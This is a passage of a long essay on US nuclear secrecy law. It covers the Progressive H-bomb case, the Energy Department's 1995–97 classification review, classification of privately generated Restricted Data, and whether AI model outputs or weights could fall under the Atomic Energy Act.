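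Kidder's study group is a serious problem for the synthesis argument. The more valuable a combination of public facts is, the more reason a foreign government has to look for it, so suppressing an article that combines them does least to stop the governments searching hardest for that combination. Bethe's point about temptation is a better defense of secrecy because it concerns countries that would not otherwise have looked. Kidder replied that those countries would have to conduct a series of nuclear tests, at least one of them large, and risk sanctions or even military attack. He thought these risks would influence them far more than a magazine article that might be wrong. Bethe accepted that a hydrogen bomb took a great deal of work but said he believed in "defense in depth", with secrecy about the principle as the first line.

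Bethe and Kidder never agreed about France. Bethe thought the secret must be hard to discover because French scientists, who were competent and wanted the bomb badly, had needed ten years to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The gap was actually eight years, because he dated the first French test to 1958 instead of 1960. Kidder answered that other technical or political problems might have caused the delay, and that the French had not had the disclosures of 1976. Wellerstein notes that French officials felt they needed to test a hydrogen bomb soon after China tested one in 1967, which is some evidence for a political cause.

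In his last letter to Kidder, a short handwritten note, Bethe still disagreed about the French but wrote "you are right" about two of the published items. In the letter Bethe was answering, Kidder had said that one item contained something the government's own guide classified, and that the other cited a scientific paper containing what the item itself left out. According to Morland, Kidder reads the note as an admission that the secret had been in the public domain for years, but Bethe seems to have conceded only those two points. He did not say that the article was harmless or withdraw his affidavit. The corrections still weakened his sworn statement that the concepts were not in the public literature, but the letters never reached the court.

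### The library reports and the Hansen letter

In May, when a visitor found a secret weapon report on the open shelves at Los Alamos, the defense asked Warren to lift the injunction. Two reports were involved, and the parties agreed in writing that one of them revealed everything the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Warren had found in March that a correct description of the American type of design existed "nowhere in the public domain", but anyone could have read one at Los Alamos.

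Warren's second opinion, of June 15, 1979, left the injunction in place. He relied on a 1975 appeals court ruling that classified information is not in the public domain until officials disclose it. The appeals court had reasoned that readers treat rumors with suspicion but believe an official in a position to know. Warren held that declassifying reports by mistake did not put them in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had seen them. The defense also submitted newspaper and magazine articles, which the government dismissed as "literature of speculation", and Warren largely agreed with the government.

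His conclusion fits poorly with the reason for the rule. If readers believe official sources, a genuine laboratory report was more useful to a foreign program than anything Morland could write. If an agent had copied it, the injunction protected very little. Warren's uncertainty should have counted against the government, which had the burden of justifying a prior restraint. Instead he wrote that there was "no showing" that the injunction had become ineffectual, as if the defense had to prove that an agent had copied the report.

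The second opinion also weakens the argument about synthesis. Warren explained that in March he had thought two of the article's three main concepts might already be public, and that he had issued the injunction because the third was not. By this account, the injunction mainly protected one unpublished idea, although Warren still emphasized that only Morland had described all three together. The defendants could not read this explanation, and Knoll was still waiting for permission in November.

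The appeal moved slowly, partly because of the magazine's own choices. On July 2 the U.S. Supreme Court (1979) refused to order a faster hearing. The defendants had not properly requested one until June 15 and had taken 81 days to file their opening brief. A dissenting opinion argued that appeals courts should review an injunction against publication without unnecessary delay, whatever the defendants had done.

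Three appeals judges heard the case in Chicago on September 13. By then, according to Knoll, the government was arguing that the First Amendment did not protect "technical" information. That would have been a much broader exception than the one for troopships.

Meanwhile, people outside the case were spreading the information. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes a letter in which Argonne physicists told Senator John Glenn where the secret had already appeared in print. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers published it. Then Charles Hansen, a nuclear weapons hobbyist, gave his own account of the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. On September 15 the government obtained a restraining order barring the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing Hansen's letter. The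 Madison *Press Connection* printed it in full the next day.

On September 17 the Justice Department announced it would seek to dismiss both cases, and The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* linked the decision to the *Press Connection*'s publication. The appeals court lifted the injunction on September 28, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. Knoll had long suspected the government would drop a case it was losing at the first face-saving opportunity. He was not neutral, but Wellerstein also thinks the government backed down when it looked as if it might lose.

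### What the lawsuit confirmed

Before the suit, Morland's article was another outsider's account of the hydrogen bomb, and a foreign weapons program could not have known whether to believe it. Government witnesses then publicly swore, in unclassified affidavits, that it was more accurate and complete than anything previously published. If the difficulty with the open literature was telling good hints from bad ones, these affidavits made that easier. Kidder complained to Bethe that officials had been far too quick to validate the article. He thought they had also told the world that someone with only an economics degree could find the secret, which would encourage other countries to try.

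The secrecy around the trial also revealed information. The magazine printed its affidavits with the word "deleted" wherever the government had cut text, and each gap showed roughly where officials thought the sensitive material lay. The defense lawyers later counted more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts in the record that had stated at least one of the three concepts. The government had not sued over any of them, so suing *The Progressive* made Morland's version stand out.

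By Warren's rule, Hansen's letter was an amateur's speculation in a small newspaper and put nothing in the public domain. But the Justice Department's spokesman said the department was dropping the suits because a Madison newspaper had published "restricted data", and so he also confirmed to readers of the *Press Connection* that Hansen had got at least something right.

Bethe asked Kidder what else the government should have done. He wrote that the situation would be intolerable if officials let every major secret appear for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder agreed that the government should defend real secrets. But he thought that if it was going to lose the case because so much was already in print, it should have let the article appear without comment.

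Kidder's advice is sensible but hard to follow. Officials had about a week to decide, and they did not know about the reports on the library shelves. A government that sues only over real secrets confirms a secret every time it sues. It could avoid this by suing over some harmless articles too, but that would be an abuse of the courts. The private offer to rewrite the article was less revealing than a lawsuit, because only the editors would have learned which passages mattered.

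### Whether publication helped anyone build a bomb

There is no good evidence that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein found that, with the possible exception of Israel, no country without a hydrogen bomb developed one during the rest of the Cold War. South Africa and Argentina, the countries that worried Bethe most, never built one. India said it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea said it tested one in 2017. By then, simple explanations of the weapon had been in books for years, so even if engineers in either country had read Morland's article, it would be very hard to show that it saved them any time.

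None of this proves that the article was harmless. Most governments had strong reasons not to build a hydrogen bomb, regardless of what they knew about it, and a government that used the article to speed up a secret program would not have said so. Warren may therefore have been right that the article could save someone time. His finding that the damage would be immediate looks wrong, since more than eighteen years passed before another country even claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb.

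Nuclear weapon designs did spread after 1979, but the best-known example involved official drawings. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, a talk at a conference on the lawsuit, describes how Libya bought a bomb design that China had given Pakistan. The seller was the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's bomb. The speaker thought the design mattered less than the equipment for producing nuclear material, and Libya had a contract for about 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Libya was buying a fission bomb, so the example does not test Warren's prediction directly. But it suggests that a government with money would rather have a tested design and the equipment to use it than a journalist's reconstruction.

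Publication did not do much for public debate either. Morland later wrote that reporters showed "polite uninterest" when he explained the secret at a press conference. Wellerstein cites a former official of the government's arms control agency who concluded that the article had not increased public scrutiny of nuclear weapons or pressure for arms control. Wellerstein himself thinks the article did show that information was not the main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb. Kidder had hoped that giving up the illusion of secrecy would make governments concentrate on controlling fissile material, but there is little sign that the article had this effect.

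### The precedent

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit heard arguments in the case but never ruled on them. Its published entry, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), is dated October 1 and contains only the case's details and the word "dismissed". The Supreme Court had dealt only with the speed of the appeal.

Other judges may cite Warren's two published opinions but do not have to follow them, because a federal district judge's decisions do not bind other courts. The opinions are also weaker precedents than most, because Warren was deciding only whether to restrain the magazine until a trial that never took place, and the appeals court then lifted his injunction. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's description of his opinion as a continuing precedent for judicial decisions on classification is true only in the sense that a later judge might find it persuasive.

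Such a judge would find four main rulings in the opinions:

- "Communicating" Restricted Data includes publishing it in a magazine.
- The Atomic Energy Act, as applied to *The Progressive*, was not unconstitutionally vague or overbroad.
- The danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act.
- The government does not lose its right to protect a secret by declassifying it by mistake.

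Warren applied the Act to a private writer's work, but he did not separately examine whether Congress can make a citizen's own ideas secret from the moment he has them.

The defense wanted a ruling on that question and tried to keep the case going. In a brief of September 24, which Knoll quotes, the magazine's lawyers argued that the same thing could happen again and escape review again. The government could choose its cases carefully and drop any that became awkward, or somebody else could publish the material first. Either way, the defendants would already have lost their right to publish for months.

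The Justice Department also announced a preliminary inquiry into whether anyone had violated the Act or the court orders. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (1979), a newspaper report from that week, describes Energy Department officials as more interested in finding out who had leaked classified information than in prosecuting the *Press Connection*.

Many journalists were probably relieved that the case ended without a decision. Goodale had thought the government's legal theory dangerous, but in March he had advised against pressing for a final ruling because the facts were unsympathetic and the courts were increasingly conservative. The government kept a statute that an appeals court might have struck down. It can still threaten to use the statute, and a publisher who wants to challenge it must first risk an injunction.

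## The Energy Department's review of nuclear secrecy, 1995–1997

The *Progressive* case left the Atomic Energy Act unchanged, and the Energy Department kept classifying information under it. After the Cold War, officials set out to check whether all their secrets still needed protection. The Fundamental Classification Policy Review, which began in February 1995, was the first to cover every kind of nuclear secret since the Tolman Committee sorted the Manhattan Project's information into three classes fifty years earlier.

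### Why officials looked again

In March 1990 the Department of Energy's Under Secretary ordered a study of whether the department's secrecy rules would suit the coming decade. The resulting *Classification Policy Study* (1993) drew on more than 200 interviews. During the study, the Soviet Union broke up and the world learned of Iraq's secret weapons program. These events gave the department less reason to hide information from Moscow and more reason to hide it from countries that had never built a bomb.

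Many interviewees thought the department kept too much secret, but they disagreed about what to release. The reviewers considered abolishing Restricted Data or replacing it with the system for ordinary secrets. They decided to keep it because they thought it was better designed for protecting scientific and technical information over a long time. Their most far-reaching proposal was a top-to-bottom review of what "should, and can, be protected".

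Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary took up the idea as part of her Openness Initiative. When she launched the initiative in December 1993, she disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret. Until then, according to the Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001), officials had mostly declassified information piece by piece, when the weapons program needed something released.

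Albert Narath, an executive at Lockheed Martin, led the review. More than 80 senior people from the weapons complex and the Defense Department took part. Seven working groups divided up the headquarters guides, with some deliberate overlap. Their members needed clearances because they had to discuss secret information to decide what should stay secret. The public could comment in writing or at meetings. Commenters asked mainly for records about health, pollution and the size of the stockpile, and generally agreed that critical weapon designs should stay secret. The Department of Energy published the group's report in October 1997 without its classified appendices, so the public knows how many topics the group wanted to release or protect more strictly, but has no full list of either.

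The naval reactor program reviewed its own secrets more carefully. Two laboratories separately assessed each of about 600 topics, then compared their answers until they agreed. Headquarters made a third assessment. Together they recommended releasing or downgrading only 21 items. A program may be reluctant to give up its own secrets, but separate assessments can also show how often experts disagree about the same topic, and that figure would have been worth publishing.

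### Three kinds of information

Some dangerous information is impossible to keep secret for long, because other people can find it out for themselves. Narath's group used the word "protectability" for how far secrecy can keep a piece of information from an adversary. It adapted a scheme of Quist's that sorts information into human decisions, facts of nature and techniques. The plant that paints bombs gray can supply a harmless example of each:

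| Kind of information | The group's term | Example | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | Subjective | How many bombs to paint this month | Only through a spy or a leak |
| Facts of nature | Objective | The temperature at which the paint blisters | By measuring it |
| Techniques | Technical | A way to make the paint stick | By copying it, or by inventing it or another way |

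The group called human decisions "unconditionally protectable" as long as the people who know them keep them under strict control. Many of these decisions also lose their importance on a predictable date. Once a rocket has taken off, for example, its launch date is no longer worth hiding.

To hide the size of the stockpile, officials had also classified production plans, costs, reactor records and shipments, because an outsider might have used them to estimate it. The review group conceded in its report that this kept a vast amount of information from the public.

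A fact of nature is the same in every country, so any skilled investigator may discover it. Officials have to estimate how much time and money discovering it would take, and track outsiders' progress. The group thought some facts could stay secret for a long time, particularly those learned from nuclear weapons tests, which few countries can repeat. It also expected a surprising breakthrough to be easier to protect than the next step in a steady line of research.

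Techniques fall between the other two. A technique has to obey the laws of nature, but several techniques may do the same job. A rival might search methodically for years without finding the American one, or might quickly think of a cheaper one. Estimates of the effort a rival would need can therefore be too high or too low, and keeping one technique secret does not stop a rival from using others. Techniques also have no natural expiry date, which helps explain why the 1992 study preferred to keep Restricted Data. The scheme covers only what people can write down, so it leaves out tacit knowledge.

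Being able to protect a secret does not make it worth keeping. Inventories are among the easiest facts to protect, but the group wanted to publish the country's stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium because the surplus was so large that the totals no longer mattered. Publication can also encourage other countries to disclose information. Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997), an outside panel that advised the Energy Secretary, report that in 1994 the department published the remaining dates and yields of American nuclear tests. Russia published its own list in July 1996, citing the American one.

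### Principles for drawing the line

The department's policy had been to balance four aims, which included preventing the spread of weapons and promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy. Narath's group instead proposed 21 principles, based on the idea that secrecy needs "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". Nobody would have to show that releasing a fact would do any good. The color of a bomb, for example, would be public unless an official could explain how an enemy might use it, even if no citizen had asked about it.

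The principle most relevant to the line between physics and weapon design is "Open communication of fundamental science does not preclude classification of implementing technology." Under a companion principle, officials should not classify basic science unless it reveals details of weapon design or material production, or there is a compelling reason to think it would significantly help someone toward a nuclear capability. A technique can therefore stay classified even when the science behind it is in textbooks, and officials cannot classify that science just because somebody could build on it.

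These principles do not define "fundamental" or "implementing", so they do not resolve W. H. Davis's 1946 objection that the two kinds of knowledge merge into each other. They also conflict with some of the group's other advice, so an official who is unsure whether to keep a fact secret could cite guidance for either choice. The principles require an official who wants secrecy to identify a risk, but the group also advised officials to "err on the side of protection rather than disclosure" when judging how useful weapon information would be to an adversary.

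### Rules for borderline cases

The group's simplest rule separated a general concept from its details. The broad operating principles of the main types of nuclear weapon were already public and stayed so, while particular designs and test results remained secret. For plants that produce bomb material, the group wanted to protect "core technologies", the features that make a process practical or efficient. It also asked the department to publish an unclassified definition of them so that the public would understand the reason for the secrecy. Whether information makes a process practical is a better test than how detailed it is, because a long description may be less useful than a single sentence that solves the main problem.

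For some data on how matter behaves under extreme conditions, the group used a cut-off by atomic number. Data on elements up to the cut-off could be public, while data on heavier elements could be secret. For one property, data on the heavier elements were to be secret only at temperatures beyond the reach of laboratory experiments, so the limit would rise as laboratories reached higher temperatures. Reviewers can apply such a rule consistently without knowing much about weapons, but it is crude because some data on heavy elements are surely harmless.

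The group made an exception for secret data already used in weapon calculations. These data would stay secret regardless of the element, because classified experiments might have influenced them.

The group applied the same concern about where numbers come from to computer programs. The old policy dated from a time when only weapon designers had very large computers. By the 1990s many research centers had comparable machines, and outside scientists could help improve the methods. Under the group's rule, a new program would be secret if its developers had calibrated it on nuclear tests or other classified experiments, or if it contained design information, classified data or certain special methods. Two programs might therefore solve the same equations, but only the calibrated one would be secret. This is sensible because the adjustments contain information from the tests that an outsider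 could not get by calculation alone.

Laboratory experiments required more judgment. The group's test was how closely an experiment resembled a weapon. An experiment would be unclassified if it differed significantly from a weapon or its parts in size, shape, material or source of energy, and if its proportions revealed no secrets. Only someone who knew the secret design could judge the resemblance, so a university physicist could not use this rule to tell in advance whether an experiment was safe to publish.

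Finally, the group classified any analysis that uses data from an unclassified range to work out properties in a classified one. Suppose officials publish how the gray paint behaves up to 100 degrees but keep its behavior at higher temperatures secret. An engineer who extends the curve of the public measurements to 200 degrees has then produced classified information.

Without this rule, an employee could get around every cut-off in print, but the rule does little to stop a foreign physicist from extending the same curve. The physicist already has the answer if the extended curve is accurate, and an inaccurate one gives little away, though the real measurements are then worth protecting. The rule is most useful between these extremes, when several curves are plausible and someone with secret knowledge can tell which is right. The government had made a similar argument about Morland's choice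 among published hints.

The group was less concerned about approximate numbers. Where communities needed to know how much of a hazardous material an accident might involve, it suggested publishing an upper limit instead of the exact amount. It also saw little risk in estimates that outsiders could make from a plant's averages.

### High fences and old designs

The National Research Council had given the department similar advice in 1995, while the review was under way. The last chapter of its report, *Summary of Recommendations*, calls for "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict security for a few narrowly defined subjects and little or none for the rest. Anyone who wanted to keep a subject secret would have to justify it, and the benefits of secrecy would have to clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

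Meserve and colleagues write that a smaller classification system might protect secrets better, because guards, money and attention are limited and trivial secrets reduce the system's credibility. The old argument that secrecy slows research had also become more important to the weapons laboratories, which could no longer test weapons and had to attract young scientists who might prefer to publish their work.

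Declassification is difficult mainly because information the United States no longer needs may still be useful to a beginner. In June 1991, international inspectors in Iraq photographed trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium by a method from the Manhattan Project. The nuclear powers had long since replaced that method, and most experts had expected a new program to choose a more modern one. According to the Meserve panel, Iraq chose the old method because it best suited inexperienced engineers. When the engineers failed to improve some of the key parts, they went back to the American design of the 1940s.

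The example is good evidence that old technology can help a newcomer, so officials cannot release information simply because it is old, and an area that looks narrow by subject may contain fifty years of documents. The example does not show that secrecy would have stopped Iraq, which obtained the design anyway. It also does not refute the case for high fences, since the panel used the example and still wanted a narrower system.

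Narath's group gave the age of information different weight in different subjects. It declared that there was "no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design" and recommended few changes in that area. But it wanted to release everything about the Army's discontinued reactors and to publish production schedules for any type of weapon that the government had retired and completely dismantled. These distinctions make sense, because a bomb built to an old design would still explode, while the production schedule of a weapon that no longer exists reveals nothing about current military strength.

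### What became of the recommendations

The group proposed declassifying 62 topics and giving 137 others stronger protection. It also made several recommendations about the system itself:

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Declassify 62 topics | Mostly adopted |
| Protect 137 topics more strictly | Experts cut the list to about 65, and officials endorsed a restricted-access category in 2000 |
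| Mark each part of new Restricted Data documents | Optional |
| Make data secret only when the Energy Secretary designates them | Not adopted in law, but partly in regulation |
| Let the Secretary reclassify data already released | Congress allowed only a much narrower change |
| Abolish Formerly Restricted Data | Not adopted |
| Limit Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information to security matters | Not adopted |

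The department made the most progress where it could act largely by itself. Its list of declassifications had grown to 72 items. By its own count, it had fully carried out 45 of them by the end of 2000 and approved another 18. Five were still under review with other agencies, and four had been dropped. In 2000 it approved declassifying the scientific principles of radiation shielding, as long as they did not reveal the weak points of particular weapons. The department explained that private companies were advertising their expertise in the subject on the internet.

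Tighter protection for the most sensitive material took longer. The group had suggested reclassifying it as Top Secret, but officials thought this would cost too much and disrupt work, especially on computers. The Department of Defense and Department of Energy's *Report of the Joint Policy Group* (2000) instead recommended a new access category, Sigma 16. It would cover documents complete enough to let someone reproduce a working weapon and collections that gave comprehensive insight into weapons, but not generic illustrations. Each document would have a record from creation to destruction, and only people on a list of names could read it. The report's preliminary estimates add up to about 15,000 people with access to Restricted Data at the Energy Department's sites, so there was a good case for letting fewer people see the most sensitive documents.

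Portion marking, which labels each part of a document with its own classification, would have reduced future work. The department usually gave a whole document the highest classification of anything in it, so somebody later had to read every page to find out what was secret. Portion marking is still "permitted, but not required" for Restricted Data under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, although the title must be marked. Each agency sets its own policy. (TFNI is information about foreign nuclear programs that officials have moved out of Restricted Data so that intelligence agencies can share it.) The regulation forbids portion marking for documents that are secret by compilation, because no single paragraph contains the secret.

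The group proposed that Congress end automatic secrecy by changing "all data concerning" weapons and materials to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning" them. It argued that Congress had written the old wording when nobody knew where nuclear research might lead, and that officials now had detailed guides to what was sensitive. The drawback is that a new discovery might be open until somebody designated it, which was the danger that "born secret" was meant to prevent. This gap would probably have been small, since the Secretary could have designated whole subjects in advance.

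Congress did not change the definition. The department's three-step test for new information resembles the proposal because an official must decide that release would be risky, but the department could change that test without Congress. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, also presume that basic science is open and that detailed weapon designs are secret "whether in the active stockpile or retired". They therefore retain both the companion principle on basic science and the warning about old designs.

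The group wanted officials to be able to reclassify information because it thought they were timid about releasing it when they could not correct a mistake. In 2011 the department asked for a much narrower power. According to Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* (2012), Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress that some Formerly Restricted Data contained sensitive design information that needed stronger protection. The 2013 change to the Act let officials move such data back to the Restricted Data category, but it did not let them reclassify information already released to the public. It also kept the Formerly Restricted Data category, which Narath's group had wanted to abolish as confusing.

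The need for joint decisions on Formerly Restricted Data also slows releases. In a December 2000 letter listed by the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon opposed declassifying information about the nuclear stockpile. The government later published stockpile totals for 1962 to 2014.

The department had also hoped to save labor by automating part of the review. In 1994 Congress had created a program to develop software that could do the first of the two readings each document needed. By October 2000 the department was testing such a system at Sandia National Laboratories. It had to limit the test to e-mail and other electronic files, because scanning software still made too many mistakes with old paper.

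Outside scrutiny of the system has since declined. The Energy Secretary abolished the Openness Advisory Panel's parent board in 2006, and the board was restored in 2010 without the panel. In 2018 the Department of Energy dropped its annual report on nuclear secrecy, explaining that it had received only one request for the report since 1997. The 1992 study had suggested repeating the fundamental review about every six years. In 2022 the department checked all 128 guides that its guidance office maintained, but only for National Security Information, so it did not reconsider what should be Restricted Data.

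## Restricted Data created outside government, including by AI models

Because Congress kept the words "all data" in the definition, the Atomic Energy Act still covers information that the government had no part in producing. Officials have rarely had to insist on this power, since they usually got cooperation when they asked for it from a private person or company they thought had produced Restricted Data. In March 1950, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed.

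### Centrifuge companies in the 1960s

Through the 1950s the Commission avoided the problem of Restricted Data created privately. Companies could see Restricted Data only if they signed a contract or an access agreement, and whatever they then produced came under the Commission's rules. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, describes this history in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Attorney General had written in 1947 that Congress probably meant to cover private work too, but that adding a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin" to the Act would remove any doubt. The Commission forwarded the letter to Congress, which took no action.

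In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Commission could hardly refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and the Americans would have fallen behind. But it worried that cheap, easily hidden plants would help other countries get the bomb. In April 1961 it extended its permit rules to private centrifuge work, whether or not a company sought government data. The change implied that a company's own centrifuge research would be Restricted Data.

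The government was also trying to persuade its allies to keep centrifuges secret. According to the National Security Archive, leaks from those negotiations helped inspire a front-page story in the *New York Times* in October 1960, and the coverage made the technology's potential better known worldwide.

By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were well ahead of the private companies in centrifuge research, and its staff wanted to stop sharing government data with the companies. Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with permits to end their centrifuge research, and all four did. Because they complied, the Commission never had to show a court that it could force them to stop.

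Meanwhile the staff drafted a new regulation, Part 26, for what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". Anyone who wanted to share such data would need a permit. The staff had also considered forbidding private people to share or receive centrifuge data, but they feared a direct challenge on the grounds that this deprived people of property without compensation.

Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted in 1965 that the Act allowed the regulation. He thought controlling private ideas was such a drastic step that he would have expected Congress to mention it where the Act explains its other domestic controls. A Commission lawyer answered that Barrett had ignored the history, especially the public's concern in 1945 to protect "the secret of the bomb". The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal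 penalties.

The public comments of 1967 raised objections that were harder to satisfy. The New York City Bar Association thought the definition of Restricted Data gave "fragile support" for such a power, and considered the regulation an unconstitutional interference with free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint. When the Commission's lawyers narrowed the definitions to reduce vagueness, other staff members objected that the new versions left out too much. The commissioners were still unconvinced in January 1969. After five years, the Commission had not written a regulation both clear enough to be fair and broad enough to cover what worried it, and it never issued Part 26.

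### A laser-fusion company

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the Atomic Energy Commission about the company's work on using lasers to start small fusion reactions. This work might also have helped someone design a hydrogen bomb. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who consulted for KMS, recalled in an interview with the American Institute of Physics that he had gone to the Commission's headquarters and told the director of classification about the work. Brueckner had also held a classified contract with the Commission, so it may have been hard to tell which ideas were purely the company's.

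Without Part 26, the Commission went back to its 1950s practice of negotiating contracts that involved no money but bound the company to secrecy. Its lawyers had earlier advised against relying on such contracts in general. They thought a government should issue rules that treat everyone equally, and called it "very unorthodox" to require private people to sign contracts. But the contracts had an advantage, because a company that has agreed to keep something secret cannot easily argue that the Act does not apply to it.

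KMS needed the Commission's approval to continue, but it stayed in business despite the secrecy. The company announced its results in a press release in May 1974, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). KMS later worked for the government, and GAO found that it had fully complied with its 1976 and 1977 contracts. The details of the early dispute are uncertain. A former director of classification told FAS that he remembered the government treating some of the company's technology as classified, but he called Wikipedia's account of the case "inaccurate in many ways". In December 1993 the Energy Department decided to declassify parts of laser fusion research, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

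### Laser enrichment and the present rule

In 1972 the Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to inform it once they had shown that a process worked, so that it could advise on secrecy. The notice was consistent with the exception for early research on new methods, and it relied on inventors to report their own work.

In the best-documented case, the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of a laser uranium enrichment process as Restricted Data in June 2001, under the 1954 Act. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing the process since 1992, and an American company, USEC, had bought the rights to develop it further in 1996. The notice in the Federal Register (2001) is less than a column long and does not identify the elements. An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" (*DOE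 Classifies Privately Held Info*, 2001), and the owners did not contest the decision.

Classification did not stop commercial development either. FAS reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina using the process, despite objections from arms control groups that it would make proliferation easier. Classification restricted who could learn the details, and the owners may not have minded, since this also kept them from competitors.

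The Secretary had to publish the notice because of a 1998 rule, which the Department adopted after public interest groups criticized the whole idea of classifying private information. The current version, in the Department of Energy's 2018 regulation, has four main parts:

- The Department may classify information that a private party generates, for example without a government contract.
- Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may do so, in writing, and neither may delegate the decision.
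- The Department must then notify the public through the *Federal Register*.
- The notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security.

Requiring the Secretary's signature protects inventors, because a junior official cannot seize a notebook based only on a classification guide. The requirement also fits awkwardly with the born-secret reading of the Act, under which private information would be secret from the moment of its creation and the Secretary would have nothing to decide. The regulation does not specify what the inventor may do with the information before the Secretary signs.

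The rule also seems to matter mainly for new inventions. FAS distinguishes these from disputes such as the *Progressive* case, in which a writer arrived at information the government had already classified. An official could argue that such information needs no new decision by the Secretary because a classification guide already covers it.

### An AI model's answer

Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue that the Act could apply to language models. They write that a model's output might well communicate Restricted Data if it contained instructions for a nuclear bomb. They think there is a "high chance" of liability even if the model combined only public sources.

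Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many bombs the bomb-paint plant painted last month, and the chatbot works out the right number from public shipping notices and job advertisements. The plant's guide classifies that number. On a literal reading of the definition, the answer is Restricted Data, because there is no exception for text that no human wrote. If the chatbot instead invented a better way to make the paint stick, which no guide covers, the Secretary would presumably have to classify the invention in writing. In practice, the government would not see either answer unless someone reported it.

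Even if a chatbot's answer is Restricted Data, there is no offense unless someone "communicates" it. This is probably the easiest part of the case for the government to prove. A chatbot is not a person in law, but the company that runs it is, and the company's computers send the answer to the user. Judge Warren had ruled that communicating includes publishing in a magazine, although the *Progressive*'s editors had read Morland's article and nobody at the company has read the chatbot's answer. The company might compare itself to a telephone network, but unlike a network, its chatbot writes the text it sends.

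It would be much harder to show that the company had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren largely assumed this once he thought the article dangerous. They add that AI developers have made this element easier to prove by warning about the risk. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that might pose real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

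A general warning of this kind seems to be weak evidence, because it shows that a company thought some future model might help somebody, but the company still would not know what this model told this user. Warren was also ruling only on a preliminary injunction, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody had tested his approach in a prosecution by September 1980, when Warren announced, according to the House Committee on Government Operations, that the government would not prosecute anyone over the *Progressive* affair.

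Prosecutors would have a much better case against a developer with specific knowledge, such as one whose own tests showed that a model reliably gave a dangerous answer and who released it anyway. A company that never tests its model therefore has less to fear from the statute than one that tests it and writes down the results, which creates an awkward incentive not to test.

### Public text in a new combination

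A language model is trained on a vast amount of public text and combines it on request, so the argument in the *Progressive* case about synthesizing public information applies to it more directly than it did to Morland. Zhang and Henderson rely on that argument, but Judge Warren later explained that his injunction had depended largely on one concept he thought nobody had published. His opinions therefore give weaker support for liability when every part of an answer is public.

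The House committee discusses two other decisions that support different conclusions. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had collected information about American aircraft production from magazines, catalogues and conversations and sent it to Germany. His sources were open to anyone "willing to take the pains to find, sift and collate" them. Collecting and combining open information in this way is close to what a language model does, although Heine did it for a hostile government.

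In a 1978 case, a researcher sought the release of names deleted from government files on the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., because he thought he could identify many of them already. The judge replied that an expert's ability to piece facts together does not automatically put the result in the public domain. The dispute was about what the government had to release, so it does not establish that the government could have stopped the researcher from publishing his guesses.

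Language models also make the old argument less certain in two ways. A model can offer the same combination to millions of people, including those who would never have searched a library, which strengthens Bethe's worry that an easy route might tempt some governments. But models make mistakes, and a reader who cannot judge a technical answer cannot tell a correct combination from a merely plausible one. Government lawyers could remove that doubt by suing over a particular answer, as the government's affidavits did for Morland's article.

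### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training and uses to produce its answers. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through the developer's own computers. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run or alter the model.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's published weights might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear information from them, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information. If a developer can prevent the model from revealing secrets, only its outputs might be born secret.

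The Act's wording gives their theory some support. The main criminal provision covers things "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data as well as the data themselves. Its list of such things includes a "model", though Congress must have meant a physical one. A weights file that reproduced a secret report word for word on request could reasonably be said to incorporate the report, much as a compressed copy would.

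The theory that a model's weights can be Restricted Data becomes doubtful when the model derives an answer that wasn't in its training data. A good physicist can do the same, and nobody considers the physicist's brain a classified document. If the ability to derive a secret were enough, any sufficiently capable model would be Restricted Data, even one trained only on textbooks. A court would need some test of how much of the answer is already in the weights and how much the user has to supply. Classifying only some of the weights wouldn't help much, because a model's knowledge is usually spread across many of them.

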